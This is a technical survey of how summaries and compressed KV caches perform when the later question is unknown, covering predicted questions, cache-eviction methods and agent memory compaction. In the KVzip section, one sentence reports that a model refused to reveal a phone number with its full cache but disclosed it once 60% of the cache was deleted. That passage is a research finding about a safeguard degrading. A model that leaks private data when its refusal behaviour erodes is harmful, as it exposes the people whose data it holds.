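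Besides being a distraction, a wrong guess can be hard to remove from a summary. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) gives the example of an interviewing system that learns a user relies on an AI model for customer reports and guesses that organizing the data takes most of the time. The user then says that the data is already organized. If the system kept its guess separate, it can delete it, but if the guess has become part of a summary, the system may have to rebuild the summary. A pipeline that prepares conclusions should therefore mark them as conclusions and store them apart from the facts.

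### What the preparation costs

To measure the savings when several questions use the same advance work, Lin and colleagues had o3-mini write about ten further questions for each of 1,595 contexts. They counted each token generated at question time as ten times as expensive as one generated in advance, because fast responses can cost about that much more. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one.

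The break-even point depends on that weight. Suppose preparing takes ten times as many tokens as one unprepared answer, and each later answer takes a fifth as many tokens as an unprepared one. If tokens used at question time count ten times as much as those used in advance, preparation lowers the weighted total from the second question on. If nobody is waiting and all tokens count equally, it lowers the total only from the thirteenth.

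The added questions were also easy to anticipate. One context lists the toys that Sofia gets out for her brother, including a tower of 28 stacking rings. The original question, how many bouncy balls came in a tube, requires adding up everything else. One of the generated questions is how many stacking rings are on the tower, although the prompt specified questions that need as many steps as the original. Real users might ask less predictable questions, and the shared preparation would then save less.

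### Measuring how predictable a question is

Lin and colleagues measured predictability with a separate language model, Llama 2 70B. Given the context, this model assigns a probability to each successive token of the question, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score:

$$\log P(q \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(q_t \mid c, q_1, \dots, q_{t-1})$$

The closer the score is to zero, the easier the question was to predict. Lin and colleagues sorted the GSM-Symbolic questions into five groups by this score and compared accuracy with and without preparation, at the smallest budget. Preparation helped more as the questions became more predictable. But the model still did far worse when it had only the context and had to answer whichever question seemed most likely than when it prepared and then saw the real question.

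The measure also reflects length and wording. If every token has a probability of one half, a 10-token question has a probability of about one in a thousand and a 30-token question about one in a billion. Lin and colleagues don't mention correcting for length. The question about Yusuf's grapes, the most predictable of its kind, is only nine words long. The least predictable is about how much time two people have left to reach the grocery store if they have already wasted 48 minutes on coffee. It is three times as long and adds a new fact, the 48 minutes, that could not have been prepared for. Lin and colleagues also note that the predictable questions are far simpler.

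For a summary, the probability that someone needs a particular fact matters more than the probability that they word their question a particular way. "Which filter did the mechanic fit?" and "Was there a change to the fuel system in March?" may each be improbable wordings, but the same few words in a summary would answer either. A better score would add up the probabilities of all the questions that depend on one fact.

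It is also unclear how much the guesses help, because a model that works on the context for longer may do better even without guessing. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't include the right control for this, an assistant that does background work in idle time but doesn't direct it at predicted needs. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes such a control.

### What generated questions tend to miss

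If predictable questions gain most from preparation, a question about a rare but decisive fact probably gains least. For example, a model reading the ferry's March entries would probably guess a question about the inspection sooner than one about the filter.

Suppose each generated question has a 1% chance of being about the filter. With 20 questions, the number Brach and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. At one question per round, at most ten of the 20 lead to a revision, which roughly halves the chance that the filter gets into the summary. Generating 100 questions would raise the 18% to 63%, but a 100-word summary has no room for 100 answers, so the program would still have to select the most important questions.

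There is some evidence that generated questions tend to be about typical things. Brach and colleagues describe their generated questions as more "canonical" than the human ones, which are more often about story details or cultural associations. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) found the same with questions about Indonesian culture. For crackers, human writers could ask about a particular kind called *kerupuk rambak*, while a model asked for the usual main ingredient. The human questions contained 8,596 different words and the generated ones 6,677. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may know more about Indonesian food.

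In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor had ChatGPT write alternatives to his own quiz and exam questions. The generated questions had an average similarity to the textbook of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for his own. This suggests they followed the source more closely, but it doesn't show which facts they asked about.

*Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) compared machine-written and human-written questions about 100 pages of legal information. General questions made up 16.8% of the machine-written set and 10.1% of the human-written set. But the machine wrote more questions, so it also produced more specific ones (2,798 against 2,413). The human writers usually read one paragraph, wrote questions about it and moved on. Someone with a legal problem starts from the problem and may never have seen the page, so neither set is a good sample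 of what such a person would ask.

None of these studies measured how often generated questions cover the facts that real users later need. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, describe a method that could help measure this. They have GPT-5.2 sort a text's content into levels, from main points down to details, and write questions for each level. A second model tries to answer the questions from summaries of different lengths, so each summary gets a separate result for details instead of one average.

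Gong and colleagues also calculate how short a summary could be. If a level has *N* questions and a summary answers *k* of them, the loss is *N* − *k*. The ideal summary at that level states the *k* facts that take the fewest words. If four facts take 5, 8, 12 and 25 words, a 25-word summary can state the first three. This treats all facts at a level as equally important, so a summary that leaves out the longest fact counts as ideal even if that fact explains an accident. A model also writes the questions, and it might leave the filter out of the lowest level as well.

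Questions can also be predicted from past ones. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (Thomas, 2026) describes a system for company databases that reruns the previous day's top 50 queries every night to have fresh answers ready. Thomas reports that the share of questions with a ready answer rises from about 20% in the first week to over 90% after twelve weeks. This is one developer's account of his own system, but it is plausible for routine reports, which people request repeatedly. The question about the power failure is first asked after the accident, so a list of popular past questions wouldn't include it.

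A designer who knows the subject can reduce this problem without knowing the question. The prompt for the March leaf could ask for questions about anything that changed, went missing or departed from the usual procedure, instead of anything important. The questions would then have a good chance of covering the filter. This method relies on the designer's idea of what tends to cause trouble instead of what the model selects as important, so it works only for kinds of trouble the designer expected.

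### Guessed questions in a tree

Brach and colleagues tested their method only on single documents, and there seems to be no published test of it in a tree with several layers. The closest systems each lack part of it. Luo and colleagues build a tree around sub-questions, but only after the real question arrives. Gong and colleagues write questions for several levels of a text in advance, but use them to assess summaries and search the text, not to revise the summaries. *Panini* (2026) stores the text itself as question-and-answer pairs, linked by the people and things they mention, and follows the links when a question arrives. Neither Gong and colleagues' search nor *Panini*'s depends on shortening each chunk to a fixed number of words.

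Applying the loop to the leaves would be straightforward. The model would read each chunk 12 times, once to write the questions, once for the first summary and ten times for the revisions. If the merging steps use the same loop, the model would read about 106,000 words to prepare the ferry tree, not counting prompts and lists of questions. To answer each question, it reads 9,000 words with a fully conditioned tree but only 200 at the top of a prepared tree. The prepared tree would therefore require less total reading from about the twelfth question.

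The merging steps are harder. If a merging step writes its questions from the four summaries it receives, the questions can only cover facts that the leaves kept, so the revised summary can score perfectly and still omit the filter. The program could instead pass up the questions written at the leaves, but with 20 questions per leaf, the merging step would have 80 questions to cover in 100 words and would need a way to rank them.

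Bridge facts are harder still, because each leaf writes its questions from one chunk. The March leaf can ask which filter the mechanic fitted, but not whether that filter caused the power failure, since the failure isn't in its chunk. A model that read the whole log could ask this, but a text that needs a tree is too long to read at once. The program could build the tree once, have the top step write questions about whatever the summaries leave unexplained, and send those down for a second pass before any user asks a question. If the June finding about the clogged filter reaches the top summary, one of these questions might be where the finer filter came from, which the March leaf could then answer.

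## Compressed model caches as a controlled test of hiding the question

In most of the experiments so far, giving a summarizer the question also changed something else. Ross and colleagues' question-conditioned snippets were far shorter than their generic summaries, and GraphRAG used smaller chunks than the version without a graph. Research on compressing a language model's working memory offers a cleaner comparison, because the same program can shorten the same text to the same size with the question visible or hidden.

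### What a cache holds

When a model reads a text, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token. The key determines which later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they take from it. The model stores both in its key-value cache (KV cache) so it doesn't have to reread the text for every word it writes.

To write the next word, the model computes a query vector *q*, compares it with every key *k<sub>i</sub>*, and mixes the values *v<sub>i</sub>* accordingly:

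$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weight *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attention that token *i* receives, and *d* is the length of the vectors. Every token produces a query vector, including the tokens of a user's question, so "query" here does not mean the question itself.

*KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache for 124,000 tokens takes 16.3 gigabytes with Llama 3 8B, about as much memory as the model itself. To save memory, a program can score the cache entries and delete the lowest-scoring ones, which researchers call eviction.

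The question normally comes after the text, and the model reads from left to right, so the cache entries for the text are the same whether or not a question follows. The question can influence which entries survive compression only if the program compresses the cache after the model has read the question. *ResKV* (2026) makes its comparisons with compression both before and after the question, keeping between 10% and 40% of the cache.

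The results apply to summary trees only by analogy. Eviction selects which cache entries to keep. It writes nothing new and has no merging steps. The model has also processed the whole text, while a leaf summarizer has to choose what to keep from one part without seeing the rest.

The biggest difference is size. The cache takes 16.3 gigabytes for 124,000 tokens, or about 131,000 bytes per token, while a token of English text takes about four. Even a tenth of the cache is over 3,000 times as large as the text, so the index problem's lower bound doesn't force any loss. Accuracy falls because the remaining entries no longer hold what the model needs in a form it can use. Deleting 90% of a cache is therefore not equivalent to summarizing a text at 10 to 1.

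### Reusing a cache made for another question

SnapKV, a widely used method from 2024, keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention from the last few dozen tokens of the prompt. If the prompt ends with a question, most of those tokens belong to the question.

Kim and colleagues tested SnapKV on SQuAD, which has several questions for each passage. Accuracy was high when SnapKV compressed the passage again for each question, but fell sharply when it compressed the passage for the first question and reused that cache for the others. Compressing again requires the model to reread the passage for every question, as in a fully conditioned tree.

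One of the passages, about the University of Notre Dame, shows why reuse fails. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary is said to have appeared in Lourdes, and another asks what stands in front of the Main Building. Kim and colleagues measured how much attention each cache entry received for each question, and the entries that mattered for one mostly didn't matter for the other. A single passage of 163 tokens doesn't show how often two questions need different entries.

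Summaries can fail in the same way. If the ferry's leaves write their summaries for the question "Did the ferry pass its inspection?", the March summary will describe the inspection in detail and probably omit the filter. That summary could easily be worse than a generic one for answering the question about the power failure, because its 100 words cover a different subject. A pipeline that saves question-conditioned summaries should therefore save the question with each one, so that a later step can check which question the summary was written for.

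### Keeping what the model needs to repeat the text

KVzip, Kim and colleagues' own method, never uses the question. After the model has read the text, KVzip gives it the prompt "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the text itself, in sections of about 2,000 tokens. Each cache entry's score is the highest attention it receives from any token during this repetition. The reasoning is that if the model could recite the whole text from a cache, it should also be able to use that cache to answer any question about the text.

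On 12 sets of tasks, with texts of up to 170,000 tokens, KVzip made the cache three to four times smaller with negligible loss of accuracy. It also roughly halved the time the model spent on attention while writing. When the question was hidden, SnapKV and similar methods lost accuracy after deleting only 10% of the cache. How much KVzip could delete depended on the text. It could delete 90% of the cache for some repetitive texts, but deleting 70% reduced accuracy on one retrieval task.

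Repeating the text prepares for every possible question, because it treats all parts of the text as equally important. It is also slow: Kim and colleagues estimate that compression takes about twice as much computation as reading the text. *VarRate* (Esmat, Shah and Jannesari, 2026) reports that it added 372% to the reading time for a text of 16,000 tokens.

The cache affects how the model behaves as well as what it knows. Llama 3.1 8B refused to give out a phone number from its text with the full cache, but gave it after KVzip deleted 60% of the entries. The compressed cache had kept the number but lost whatever had made the model refuse.

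Chari and Van Durme (2025), in *Compactor*, use a cheaper signal that doesn't depend on the question either. Their method favours tokens whose keys are unlike the others, which it measures with leverage scores. If the keys form the rows of a matrix *K*, the score of token *i* is

$$\ell_i = \lVert U_i \rVert^2, \qquad K = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is row *i* of *U* in the singular value decomposition of *K*. A token scores high if no combination of other tokens could easily replace its key. Compactor combines this with a measure of how much attention each token receives from its neighbours, including later ones.

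Compactor also chooses how much to delete from each text, because a list of random identifiers can be compressed much less than a series of similar examples. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, it matched the full cache's performance with 63% less memory on average. A rule that keeps unusual tokens might also keep the entry about the ferry's finer filter among months of routine entries, if the keys reflect what makes that entry unusual.

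### Averaging over future queries

Of the systems covered here, *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) comes closest to a literal hedge. It scores each cache entry by the average attention it will receive from future query vectors, much as the coverage formula weights each fact by the probability that someone asks about it.

Devoto and colleagues assume that future query vectors follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*. The average for each key then has an exact formula:

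$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right] = \exp\left(\frac{\mu \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{k_i^\top \Sigma\, k_i}{2d}\right)$$

The first term favours keys that suit the average query. The second favours keys that suit some queries very well, even if they suit the average query poorly. The program turns the results into shares that add up to 1, multiplies each share by the size of the entry's value, and deletes the entries with the lowest scores.

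The weak point of Expected Attention is its forecast. It takes the forecast's mean and covariance from the query vectors of the text itself, so it assumes that a question about a maintenance log will use the cache much as another page of the log would. *Sleep-time Compute* instead has a model write possible questions in words.

Devoto and colleagues hid the question in their compression tests. They ran Qwen3 8B on 4,000-token texts from RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text. With half the cache deleted, the Expected Attention method scored 94.7 and SnapKV 55.7, compared with 95.3 for the full cache. With 90% deleted, Expected Attention led SnapKV by 65.4 to 19.2 on Qwen3 but trailed it by 30.6 to 43.4 on Llama 3.1 8B.

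A forecast can also use synthetic questions. According to *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026), the developers of Attention Matching found that adding such questions to a prompt that repeats the text made little difference.

### Describing the task instead of asking the question

A designer may know what kind of questions to expect without knowing the exact questions. *TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) puts this knowledge into a "task guide" of two or three sentences. For a murder mystery, the guide might be "Track physical evidence, suspicious behaviors, and character alibis." That covers both the poison one character hides in her purse and another character's argument with the victim.

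The program adds the guide after the text, scores each cache entry by the attention it receives from the guide multiplied by the size of the entry's value, and then removes the guide. A model can write candidate guides from a sample of real questions, if there is one. In each of four rounds, the program tests the candidates on 50 examples, keeps the best two, and has the model write three more. This takes about 25 minutes and is done once per task. On three question-answering sets, revising an existing guide this way changed scores by between −0.5 and +3.1 points.

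On 14 LongBench tasks with three quarters of the cache deleted, TaskPress averaged 43.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, close to the full cache's 44.4. SnapKV without the question averaged 39.4, and KVzip and Expected Attention both averaged 38.2. But TaskPress's lead over Expected Attention comes entirely from two tasks, identifying which passage a summary describes (97.5 against 48.0) and classifying questions by type (61.5 against 29.5). On the other 12 tasks, Expected Attention averaged 38.1 and TaskPress 37.0. The classification scores are also hard to interpret, because the full cache scored only 27.0.

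Using the wrong guide lowered scores only a little. On NarrativeQA, the score was 30.1 with the right guide and 27.9 to 28.3 with guides for other question-answering tasks, slightly below SnapKV without the question (28.8). A guide of more than five sentences did no better than the wrong guides.

TaskPress did worst when everything in the text matched the description. In one RULER task, the model must find a particular item in a text made up of similar items. With three quarters of the cache deleted, TaskPress scored 10.6 and KVzip scored 82.4. The leaf that read the ferry's staff register had the same difficulty with its 60 birthplaces.

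Park and Hwang also report that TaskPress did as well as or better than SnapKV with the question visible. The rate-distortion limits rule this out for the best possible compressors, but not for real ones. TaskPress also accounts for the size of the values, so the comparison doesn't show that a task guide is better than the question.

### The matched-budget audit

In each of these papers, the developers tested their own method. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares six methods developed by others. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the same 650 RULER questions about texts of roughly 8,000 tokens. Each method deleted 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the cache, either with the question visible or before it arrived. Within each setting, the methods differed only in their scoring rule.

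The audit also included three simple rules: delete entries at random, keep the entries with the smallest keys, or keep the start of the text and its most recent part. Luo, Liang and Xuan made 36 comparisons for each method, covering three models, three types of task and four levels of deletion. They measured the method against whichever simple rule did best in that comparison, which was usually keeping the start and the most recent text.

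The table shows the average lead over the best simple rule in percentage points, with the number of comparisons won in brackets.

| Method | What the score measures | Question hidden | Question visible | Effect of seeing the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | How far the key differs from the average key | +17.1 (31) | +18.3 (33) | 1.1 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +9.5 (21) | +19.8 (33) | 10.3 |
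| AdaKV | As SnapKV, but some parts of the model keep more entries | −1.8 (16) | +15.4 (28) | 17.2 |
| Expected Attention | Attention from modelled future queries | −5.1 (14) | −2.7 (15) | 2.4 |
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | −6.6 (13) | +13.2 (25) | 19.8 |

SnapKV clearly beat the simple rules when the question was visible, but when it was hidden, SnapKV did worse than keeping the start and the most recent text. The last 64 tokens, which SnapKV uses to choose what to keep, were then just the end of the document, and the earlier text they attend to has little to do with a question that comes later.

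With Qwen2.5 7B and 90% of the cache deleted, SnapKV scored 7.7% on retrieval with the question hidden and 23.0% with it visible. Keeping only the start and the most recent text scored 10.0%, about what one would expect from keeping a tenth of a text with facts planted throughout. Random deletion kept as much but scored zero, presumably because the tokens of an answer rarely all survived. KeyDiff scored 66.3%.

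The audit suggests that a method loses more from hiding the question when its score depends more on the question. The question fills SnapKV's window, affects TOVA's score through only a single token, and isn't used by KeyDiff at all. Luo, Liang and Xuan call this a hypothesis, since only six methods support it. Their conclusion that KeyDiff is the only method that still works without the question seems too strong, because TOVA still led the simple rules by 9.5 points and won 21 comparisons.

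The sixth method, H2O, needed different software to compute attention. Switching to that software lowered Qwen's score with a full cache from 89.7% to 61.1%, a larger gap than most of those between methods. Luo, Liang and Xuan therefore withdrew their ranking of H2O. The audit also left out KVzip and Compactor, two of the methods designed for a hidden question.

### Why tests of Expected Attention disagree

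Expected Attention scored 5.1 points lower on average than keeping the start and the most recent text, which seems to count against hedging. But the ranking changed when the audit also tested ordinary text from LongBench with the question hidden. With Qwen and half the cache deleted, Expected Attention beat the best simple rule by 8.4 points, and KeyDiff beat that rule by 7.2. Park and Hwang also found that Expected Attention did better on LongBench than keeping the start and the most recent text, by 7 points with Llama and 10 with Qwen3.

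The type of text may explain part of this. RULER surrounds many of its planted facts with repetitive filler, and a method that forecasts from the text will mostly predict more filler. KeyDiff benefits from this filler because a planted fact looks unusual next to it.

However, Devoto and colleagues also used RULER and got good results with Expected Attention. Their version lets some parts of the model keep more entries than others, which the audit allowed only for AdaKV. AdaKV otherwise uses SnapKV's scores, and it did 4.8 points better than SnapKV when the question was hidden. A similar gain would have brought Expected Attention almost level with the simple rules. The two tests also used different text lengths and mostly different models.

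Esmat and colleagues reached the most negative result. With the question hidden and 80% of the cache deleted, Expected Attention averaged 29.5 on three LongBench tasks, compared with 43.6 for SnapKV and 55.9 for KVzip. One of these tasks is matching a summary to its passage. In Park and Hwang's tests with Llama, Expected Attention scored far below SnapKV on that task (48.0 against 91.0) but above it on the other two. As in Ivry's audio tests, averaging over different types of question can reverse the ranking of two methods.

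Esmat and colleagues also report that hiding the question lowered Expected Attention's score by 21.7 points, while the audit found a drop of 2.4. Their explanation is that the method normally bases its forecast on a prompt that includes the question. A question is usually a tiny part of a long prompt, so the smaller drop seems more typical. But when the task is to match a summary to its passage, the question contains the whole summary.

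These tests mainly evaluate a forecast made from the text, and none of them gave Expected Attention the query vectors of real users' questions, so they don't settle whether hedging works.

### Storing entries less precisely instead of deleting them

Esmat and colleagues argue that hiding the question does serious harm only if the scores are a poor guide to what is needed to answer it and the program also deletes entries permanently. KVzip improves the scores. VarRate, Esmat and colleagues' own method, keeps SnapKV's scores but deletes nothing.

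VarRate describes most entries as a combination of standard patterns. An entry with a high score gets up to 1,024 patterns and one with a low score gets at least 16, so a score that is too low makes an entry less precise but doesn't remove it. At a fifth of the original memory, hiding the question lowered SnapKV's results by 13.0 points with Llama and 14.7 with Qwen, and VarRate's by 3.5 and 5.5. With a full cache, hiding the question hardly changed the results, so the losses came from the compression.

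With the question hidden, VarRate averaged 54.0, slightly below KVzip's 55.9, but it added only 44% to the reading time. A version that gave every entry the same number of patterns averaged 32.3, so varying the number worked much better, even when it was based on scores from the wrong part of the text.

Shortening the less important facts in a gist to labels works similarly, but the model then has to open the page for the details.

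## Agent memory and usage monitoring, where the question comes later

An AI agent that works for hours on one task, or helps the same person for months, also has to condense what it has read. But it can't wait for the question, because the question may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### A tree that grows while the agent works

Most agents solve the space problem by compaction. When the context window is nearly full, a model summarizes the history, and the agent continues from that summary and the last few turns, as *CompactionRL* (2026) describes. *Slipstream* (2026) calls compaction routine in long tasks, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that it removes 90 to 99% of the tokens.

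When the window fills again, the history starts with the previous summary, so the agent summarizes a summary. The resulting tree is lopsided, because an agent's earliest events go through every round of summarizing and its latest go through none, whereas every passage in OpenAI's book trees went through about the same number. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 8% chance of surviving 50. Facts can disappear much faster than that. In a small test in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), the first compaction dropped all ten planted facts, and the last summary, after 138 compactions, still had none. A separate store that put facts back into the context when a cue came up delivered all ten.

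Suppose the ferry's mechanic dictates his log to such an agent, which compacts its history at the end of each month. In March he mentions the finer fuel filter. On 14 June the ferry loses power, and someone asks the agent why. By then the March notes have been summarized three times, each time without that question, because the ferry hadn't yet lost power.

Within a single task, the agent already has a goal, such as fixing a bug, and can summarize for that goal. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts and finds that most contain instructions to record decisions and next steps. Such summaries suit an agent that continues its plan, but perhaps not one that later needs an error message from the first hour.

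### Raw records against summaries of page visits

In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured what a summary loses when its writer doesn't know the later task. The memories are an agent's past visits to web pages, with a median length of 7,261 tokens. The researchers stored each visit as a raw record, a summary, and a structured record with fields such as action, outcome and lesson. The program gave the writer only the page visit.

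A model then answered a later question twice, once with the memory *m* in its context and once without it. Both times the context also held the same four unrelated page visits, *F*. The utility of the memory for task *t* is the difference in reward *R*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\Delta U(m, t) = R(t \mid F \cup m) - R(t \mid F)$$

Most memories are irrelevant to most questions, so Yang and colleagues used the correct answers to find "answer-bearing" question-memory pairs, in which the memory contains the answer and few other memories do. On 139 such pairs, raw records raised accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0%. Even with the answer in its context, the model failed on 54% of the pairs, which limits how much any kind of memory could help.

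Compared with similar questions that the memory didn't answer, the raw records gained 0.32 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.45), the summaries 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) and the structured records −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.04). In an earlier run with a different set of memories, the raw records gained 0.33. Yang and colleagues point out that the intervals for the raw gain in the two runs overlap, so the runs are not evidence that the gains differ.

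The raw records were also about 29 times as long as the summaries. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the team cut each raw record to its last tokens, matching the summary's length. The full record beat this extract by 0.26 (0.15 to 0.39). The table covers 135 answer-bearing pairs.

| What the model received | Median tokens | Answer still in the text | Gain | Gain where the answer survived |
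|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full raw record | 8,344 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Matched extract | 282 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Summary | 282 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Structured record | 216 | 13% | −0.04 | 0.00 |

A blind extract therefore kept the answer more often than a model-written summary of the same length. The extract had some luck, because answers tend to come late in these records (the first 282 tokens contained only 1% of them). Its 0.05 lead in accuracy over the summary could easily be due to chance.

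The last column suggests that the summaries failed mainly by leaving the answer out. They gained 0.25 in the 24 pairs where the answer survived and nothing in the rest. An automatic text match checked whether the answer survived, and it could miss a reworded answer. But it can't have missed many, because the summaries it marked as missing the answer helped in only 6 of 111 pairs. Ross and colleagues' question-conditioned snippets kept the answer in about 95% of articles at similar or stronger compression. Encyclopedia articles may be easier to condense than records of web pages, and the two studies checked for the answer in different ways, but a gap of over 70 points is hard to explain unless conditioning on the question also helped.

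A short summary also leaves room for other material. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by padding every version to the same total length, and the raw records still gained 0.35 against 0.04 for the summaries. However, the padding consisted of extra unrelated page visits, whereas a real agent would use the space for other memories that might be relevant.

All these results come from one writer prompt. Yang and colleagues say that a writer told to keep values and identifiers might do better. Changing the model that wrote the summaries made no detectable difference, so changing the prompt seems more promising. The finding is also limited to recalling facts, because on two coding benchmarks even the raw records had no measurable effect. An agent also has to find a raw record before it can use it, and the best search method placed 40% of the memories that contained the answer among its top ten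 results.

### How many uses a summary needs

Yang and colleagues also compared gain per token, counting the tokens spent on writing. If a memory gains *u*, takes up *e* tokens each time the agent reads it, took *w* tokens to write and serves *r* questions, its efficiency is

$$\frac{u}{e + w/r}$$

A raw record takes no tokens to write, so its efficiency stays at a gain of 0.32 per 9,228 tokens however often the agent uses it. A summary gains 0.06 and takes up only 323 tokens per use, but writing it takes about 7,956 tokens once. With these rounded figures, the two are equally efficient at 5.7 uses. Yang and colleagues put the crossing point at about 5.5.

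Above that point the summary delivers more gain per token, but the raw record still gains about five times as much per question. The crossing point is very uncertain because the summary's gain could be anywhere from below zero to 0.16. The summary would overtake the raw record by the second use if its gain were 0.16, and never if it were zero. Each memory in the study served 4.86 questions on average because the design paired them that way, and real use may be lower. Of the 165 memories that contained a specific answer to any question, 119 did so for just one.

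### Why dates disappear from gists

What a generic summary loses depends on the type of question. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) tested this on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people, each spread over up to 32 sessions. The program ranks sessions by estimated importance, keeps the highest-ranked word for word, reduces the middle ones to gists of three to five sentences, and discards the rest, leaving about 4,000 of 16,000 tokens. The gist prompt asks for facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and their reasons, and open plans. A second version of the prompt adds one sentence requiring the model to keep all dates, times and durations word for word.

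These are the accuracies (%) on 1,501 questions. The rolling summary condenses everything over the limit, with an instruction to keep key facts, events and decisions.

| Type of question | Most recent text only | Rolling summary | Gists | Gists that must keep dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one place | 17.0 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Facts from several places | 15.7 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
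| Inference from general knowledge | 32.3 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 42.7 |
| Time | 13.7 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 47.0 |

Gists helped a lot with questions about facts, but for questions about time they were no better than a plain rolling summary. The questions about time weren't harder in themselves, since the same model, given the whole text of two of the conversations, answered 74.5% of them, compared with 70.6% of all questions.

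In one session, Caroline says that she went to a support group on 7 May and spoke for about ten minutes. The gist records that she attended, shared her experience and found it meaningful, but leaves out the date and how long she spoke. It reads as a complete account, and a reader couldn't work out the date from it. The prompt's list of what to preserve doesn't include dates.

With the extra sentence, the share of time expressions that survived word for word rose from 3% to 62%, and accuracy on questions about time rose by 31.4 points (interval 25.4 to 37.5). Accuracy on other types of question didn't fall, and the context grew by only 3%. So lack of space wasn't why the dates were dropped, at least in these conversations.

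Kyrkewood concludes that gists lose dates selectively. The word-for-word survival rates support this less clearly than the accuracies do, since only 8% of names and 5% of events survived in the ordinary gists. But an event can survive in other words, which is rarely true of a date. The fix is to keep phrases such as "last Tuesday" verbatim, but such a phrase is useless unless the gist also gives the date of the conversation.

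### Other results on the same conversations

Kyrkewood is an independent researcher working alone, so it matters whether others have found the same. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), also by a single author, reports an even larger loss. A model answered 62.3% of the questions about time when it had the whole conversation, but only 0.9% when it had a summary that the program updated every 40 turns. With the summary, it also answered only 5.3% of questions that combine several facts, so the result shows that summaries lose dates, but not that they lose mainly dates. A cleaner comparison in the same paper changed only what the memory stored, either pieces of the original conversation or facts that a model had extracted from it. Storing the original text scored 19.0 points higher on questions about time and 13 to 14 points higher on the other two types.

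*Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent* (Lei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ordinary summaries lose much of the evidence needed to answer questions about time and questions that require general knowledge.

Part of the difficulty may be reasoning about time. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with the whole conversation in its context answered 63.0% of questions about single facts but 17.5% of those about time. *SmartSearch* (2026) attributes most of its own shortfall on such questions to wrong inferences from evidence it had found. Difficulty reasoning about time can't explain Kyrkewood's result, where adding one sentence to the prompt tripled accuracy with the same answering model.

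Summarizing doesn't have to lose dates, either. The compacting memory in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) beat a search of stored text by 25.5 points on LoCoMo's 321 questions about time. All these studies use the same ten conversations, so they provide little evidence about whether dates also disappear from summaries of other text, such as maintenance logs.

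### Telling the summarizer what use to expect

Kyrkewood's extra sentence gives the summarizer a hint about future questions without naming one. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) make this a general rule. In what they call purpose-directed gisting, the prompt states what the gist is for. If the memory will supply facts about the user, the gist should highlight preferences, such as a Java version the user mentioned in a long message. If it will help the agent repeat an operation, the gist should record what a tool call retrieved, the settings used, and how it turned out.

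As in ReadAgent, each gist also has a pointer to the full original in a separate store, which the model can open if necessary. This approach falls between a generic summary and a question-conditioned one, because the designer needs to know only the kind of use, and a wrong guess doesn't destroy the text. For the ferry, if the stated purpose were to trace later faults to earlier changes in parts, the March gist would probably include the filter. If the purpose were to prepare for safety inspections, the gist might omit the filter, and the pointer would then help only if something else led the model to open the March original.

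Jayaram and colleagues at IBM haven't tested this part of their system. In an experiment in their preliminary report, an agent completed 73.2% of its tasks with memory and 69.6% without, but that memory consisted of guidelines learned from earlier attempts, not gists. The researchers also leave open how a program could infer the purpose by itself and whether one gist can serve several purposes.

Lei and colleagues come closest to testing the idea. They first gave a 3-billion-parameter summarizer the later question and its answer, which nearly doubled the F1 score on 500 LoCoMo questions. No real system could reach this upper limit, and it is a generous one because a summarizer that has the answer can make sure to include it. They then hid the question and instead showed the summarizer examples of good summaries written for other questions. Every set of examples beat the ordinary prompt. The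 gain was largest when the examples were of the same type as the hidden question, and mixing types kept most of it. So knowing the kind of question helps, even if the summarizer never sees the question itself.

Their full system, MemSuit, trains a summarizer to imitate one that has seen the questions. The system writes a separate entry for each topic in a stretch of conversation, so that a summary written for one question doesn't erase what another needs. With Llama 3.1 8B, MemSuit averaged an F1 score of 35.6, compared with 30.1 for the best existing system they tested. Without the trained summarizer it scored 33.4, and training the summarizer added only 0.5 points on questions about time. Training the search component contributed more.

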